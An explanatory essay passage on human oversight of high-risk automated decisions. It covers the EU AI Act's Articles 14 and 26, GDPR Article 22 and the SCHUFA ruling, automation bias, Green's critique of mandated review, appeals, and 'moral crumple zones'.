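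The main rule on oversight binds the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias)
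- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- bring the system to a safe stop.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The table compares the two articles with what the benefits officer needs.

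| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers must have it and must be able to override the system |
| Training | Reviewers must have it |
| Time | No explicit rule, though "necessary support" may include it |
| Information the system did not supply | No explicit rule |
| Protection from blame for overriding | No explicit rule |
| Feedback on outcomes | The deployer must monitor the system, but there is no explicit duty to tell reviewers how their cases turned out |

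A benefits office could give an officer a course and written power to overrule the system, then assign him 240 claims a day. This could break the law, depending on how a court interpreted "necessary support".

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names one at all. They see a mismatch in who has to deal with it. The provider must help reviewers stay aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload and training. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and may decide that a notice is enough. Wu never noticed the one above his conversation, and people in the fact-checking study followed wrong verdicts even after several warnings. (One organisation can have both roles. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent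 to sift CVs among the ways a company can become a provider.)

A provider might also protect itself by making the system express doubt about its recommendations. Reviewers would then probably catch more errors but reject more good advice, which would harm the deployer and the people the decisions affect. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not the rejection of good advice. A breach would also be hard to prove, because a single decision can't show that a reviewer was biased and the right answer is often unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should be read as requiring measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research.

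Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. But a false match between people who look very alike will probably fool both reviewers. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

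### When these duties start

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
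| AI in certain products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market or in use before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

Under the exemption for older systems, a bank that starts using a loan-scoring system in November 2027 may never have to comply if the system's design doesn't change significantly.

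A weaker duty already applies to providers and deployers, who must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI. Under wording in force since July 2026, they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only which systems are high-risk, and says that guidelines on meeting the requirements will follow. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume that is enough. The chart can be useful to its owner whether or not it improves a decision, like the fertiliser software that British farmers kept for inspectors.

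### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but people who have consented can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

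Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human for appearance's sake. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes guidance from European and British regulators meant to prevent this. Under that guidance, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and an organisation can't escape Article 22 by having someone rubber-stamp the output.

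According to Green, some guidance also warns that a decision should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That is a poor test, because the Polish job-centre clerks who rarely changed a profile would fail it even if they had read every file and the software was nearly always right.

Organisations can't avoid the AI Act in the same way. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report.

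In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in the GDPR in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Without this ruling, the applicant could have lost protection altogether, because SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

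After this ruling, a bank clerk's signature alone does not take a credit score outside Article 22. But the court set no figure for "strongly", and it is unclear whether the ruling applies differently to a clerk who reads each file carefully and one who follows the score just as often without reading anything.

The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

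The British law also lets organisations automate significant decisions in more cases than before, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the people affected about the decision and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. An organisation that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a human made it.

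### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defines precisely. Together, the seven suggest that reviewers should understand how the algorithm works, be free to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

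Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies assume. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Letting staff disagree with the algorithm doesn't help if they are usually wrong when they do. Explanations can increase trust in bad advice, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

If Green is right, requiring human review can do harm, because it reassures officials and the public about systems they might otherwise reject. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The court worried that the score might be inaccurate or biased, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with this. It upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the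 score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and that if the court distrusted the score, it should have kept it from judges until the score improved.

Green proposes that an agency first explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. The agency would need evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. It could start using the system only after public review and approval.

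The evidence in earlier sections supports much of this argument. Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, and when an AI system was better than a person, adding the person lowered performance on average. But hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, an exception that Green also cites, so people can oversee some systems usefully. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency whose staff could oversee a system usefully would be able to show it.

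Green's proposal is harder to apply when an AI system reduces errors but human review of its recommendations doesn't. Suppose caseworkers get 20% of decisions wrong on their own and 15% wrong with the system, but would also get 15% wrong if they always followed it. Their review doesn't reduce errors any further, so the agency can't show that oversight works. Read strictly, the proposal would stop the agency from using the system, and the error rate would return to 20%. Another difficulty is that the proposal calls for evidence before a system goes into use, but reviewers who do well in a trial may become less careful later.

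### What review offers besides accuracy

Human review might be worth having even if it doesn't reduce errors. Green acknowledges that people want it because an official can respond to circumstances that no rule anticipated, because automated decisions can deny people notice and a chance to challenge them, and because people find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so that the power to decide doesn't shift to machines.

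These reasons support having a human who listens much more strongly than having one who only signs. A claimant gains little dignity from an officer who approves the refusal of her claim without opening her letter. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. The person subject to the decision also needs the opportunity to understand, question and reshape it.

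An appeal gives the person affected by a decision a part in its review. It can also make the review more accurate, because that person may bring new facts and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer overturns half of the wrong refusals he sees and 5% of the correct ones. Suppose also that 60% of the people wrongly refused appeal, compared with 10% of the rest.

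| | Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 |
| Review of every refusal | 1,000 | About 73 |
| Review only on appeal | 125 | About 40 |

The same reviewer who does harm when he sees every case becomes helpful if he sees only appeals, because 24% of appealed refusals are wrong, compared with 5% of all refusals.

But this depends on who appeals. Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for human intervention, and that a remedy may come too late to prevent the harm. If only 10% of the 50 people wrongly refused appealed, the reviewer would add more errors than he removed, and the other 45 would never get a hearing. An agency that relies on appeals therefore has to make it easy to appeal.

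### The moral crumple zone

Another reason to require a signature is that someone should answer for the decision, but the person who signs may have had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". They take the blame and so protect the technology and those responsible for it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

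One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and operators who misread the situation took much of the blame.

Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. All three companies behind the software blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

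The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but according to Green, the police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an officer who reviewed 100 matches and caught nine in ten of the false ones would still let through about ten false matches and at most four correct ones. Realistically, comparing the faces more carefully would not make such a match good grounds for an arrest.

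Green concludes that only a ban on police facial recognition would prevent these harms. A narrower rule would require independent evidence before an arrest. Article 26 of the AI Act partly does this. When police use facial recognition on recorded images, they may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match. But as with the GDPR, an agency might try to get around the word "solely" by adding a token human check.

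### Evidence of performance or only of a person

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they may outperform either alone. The third is hard to achieve, since people working with AI fell short of it on average in both of the large analyses described earlier.

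Their framework also extends oversight beyond the person who reviews each case. Developers look for patterns over days or weeks and retrain the system, while compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a benefits officer who sees a wrong income figure can correct that claim, but a developer who sees 300 such errors may find their common cause.

To put this into practice, an organisation fills in a template that describes the system's risks, the reviewers' skills and authority, the limits on their resources, and how they should intervene. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that it exposed risks they might have missed. But an organisation could complete the template without testing whether its reviewers catch errors. Gaube and colleagues accept that the field still needs ways to evaluate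 oversight, and that compliance with the legal requirements is hard to test.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (also from 2026) recommends checking reviewers' reasons and the time they spend. These checks could expose a reviewer who approves each recommendation in five seconds, but a slow reviewer with plausible reasons may still miss most errors.

| Framework | What it asks for | Must anyone measure how well reviewers perform? |
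|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as amended in 2026 | A system that people can oversee, and competent reviewers with training, authority and support | No explicit requirement |
| Gaube and colleagues | A documented plan for monitoring and intervening | The template has a place for results but requires no test |
| *Just AI Governance* | Reasons, time spent and close study of individual cases | Only indirectly |
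| Green's earlier proposal | Evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts the system | Yes |

Lawmakers would struggle to set one minimum catch rate for every use, because a rate that is adequate for sorting job applications might be far too low for insulin doses. A regulator could instead ask each organisation to report its measured catch rate and false rejection rate, for instance from tests with planted errors, and explain why they are good enough for the decision at stake. The EU might not need a new law for this, because Article 14 already requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and the upcoming guidelines and technical standards could define what counts as evidence of that.
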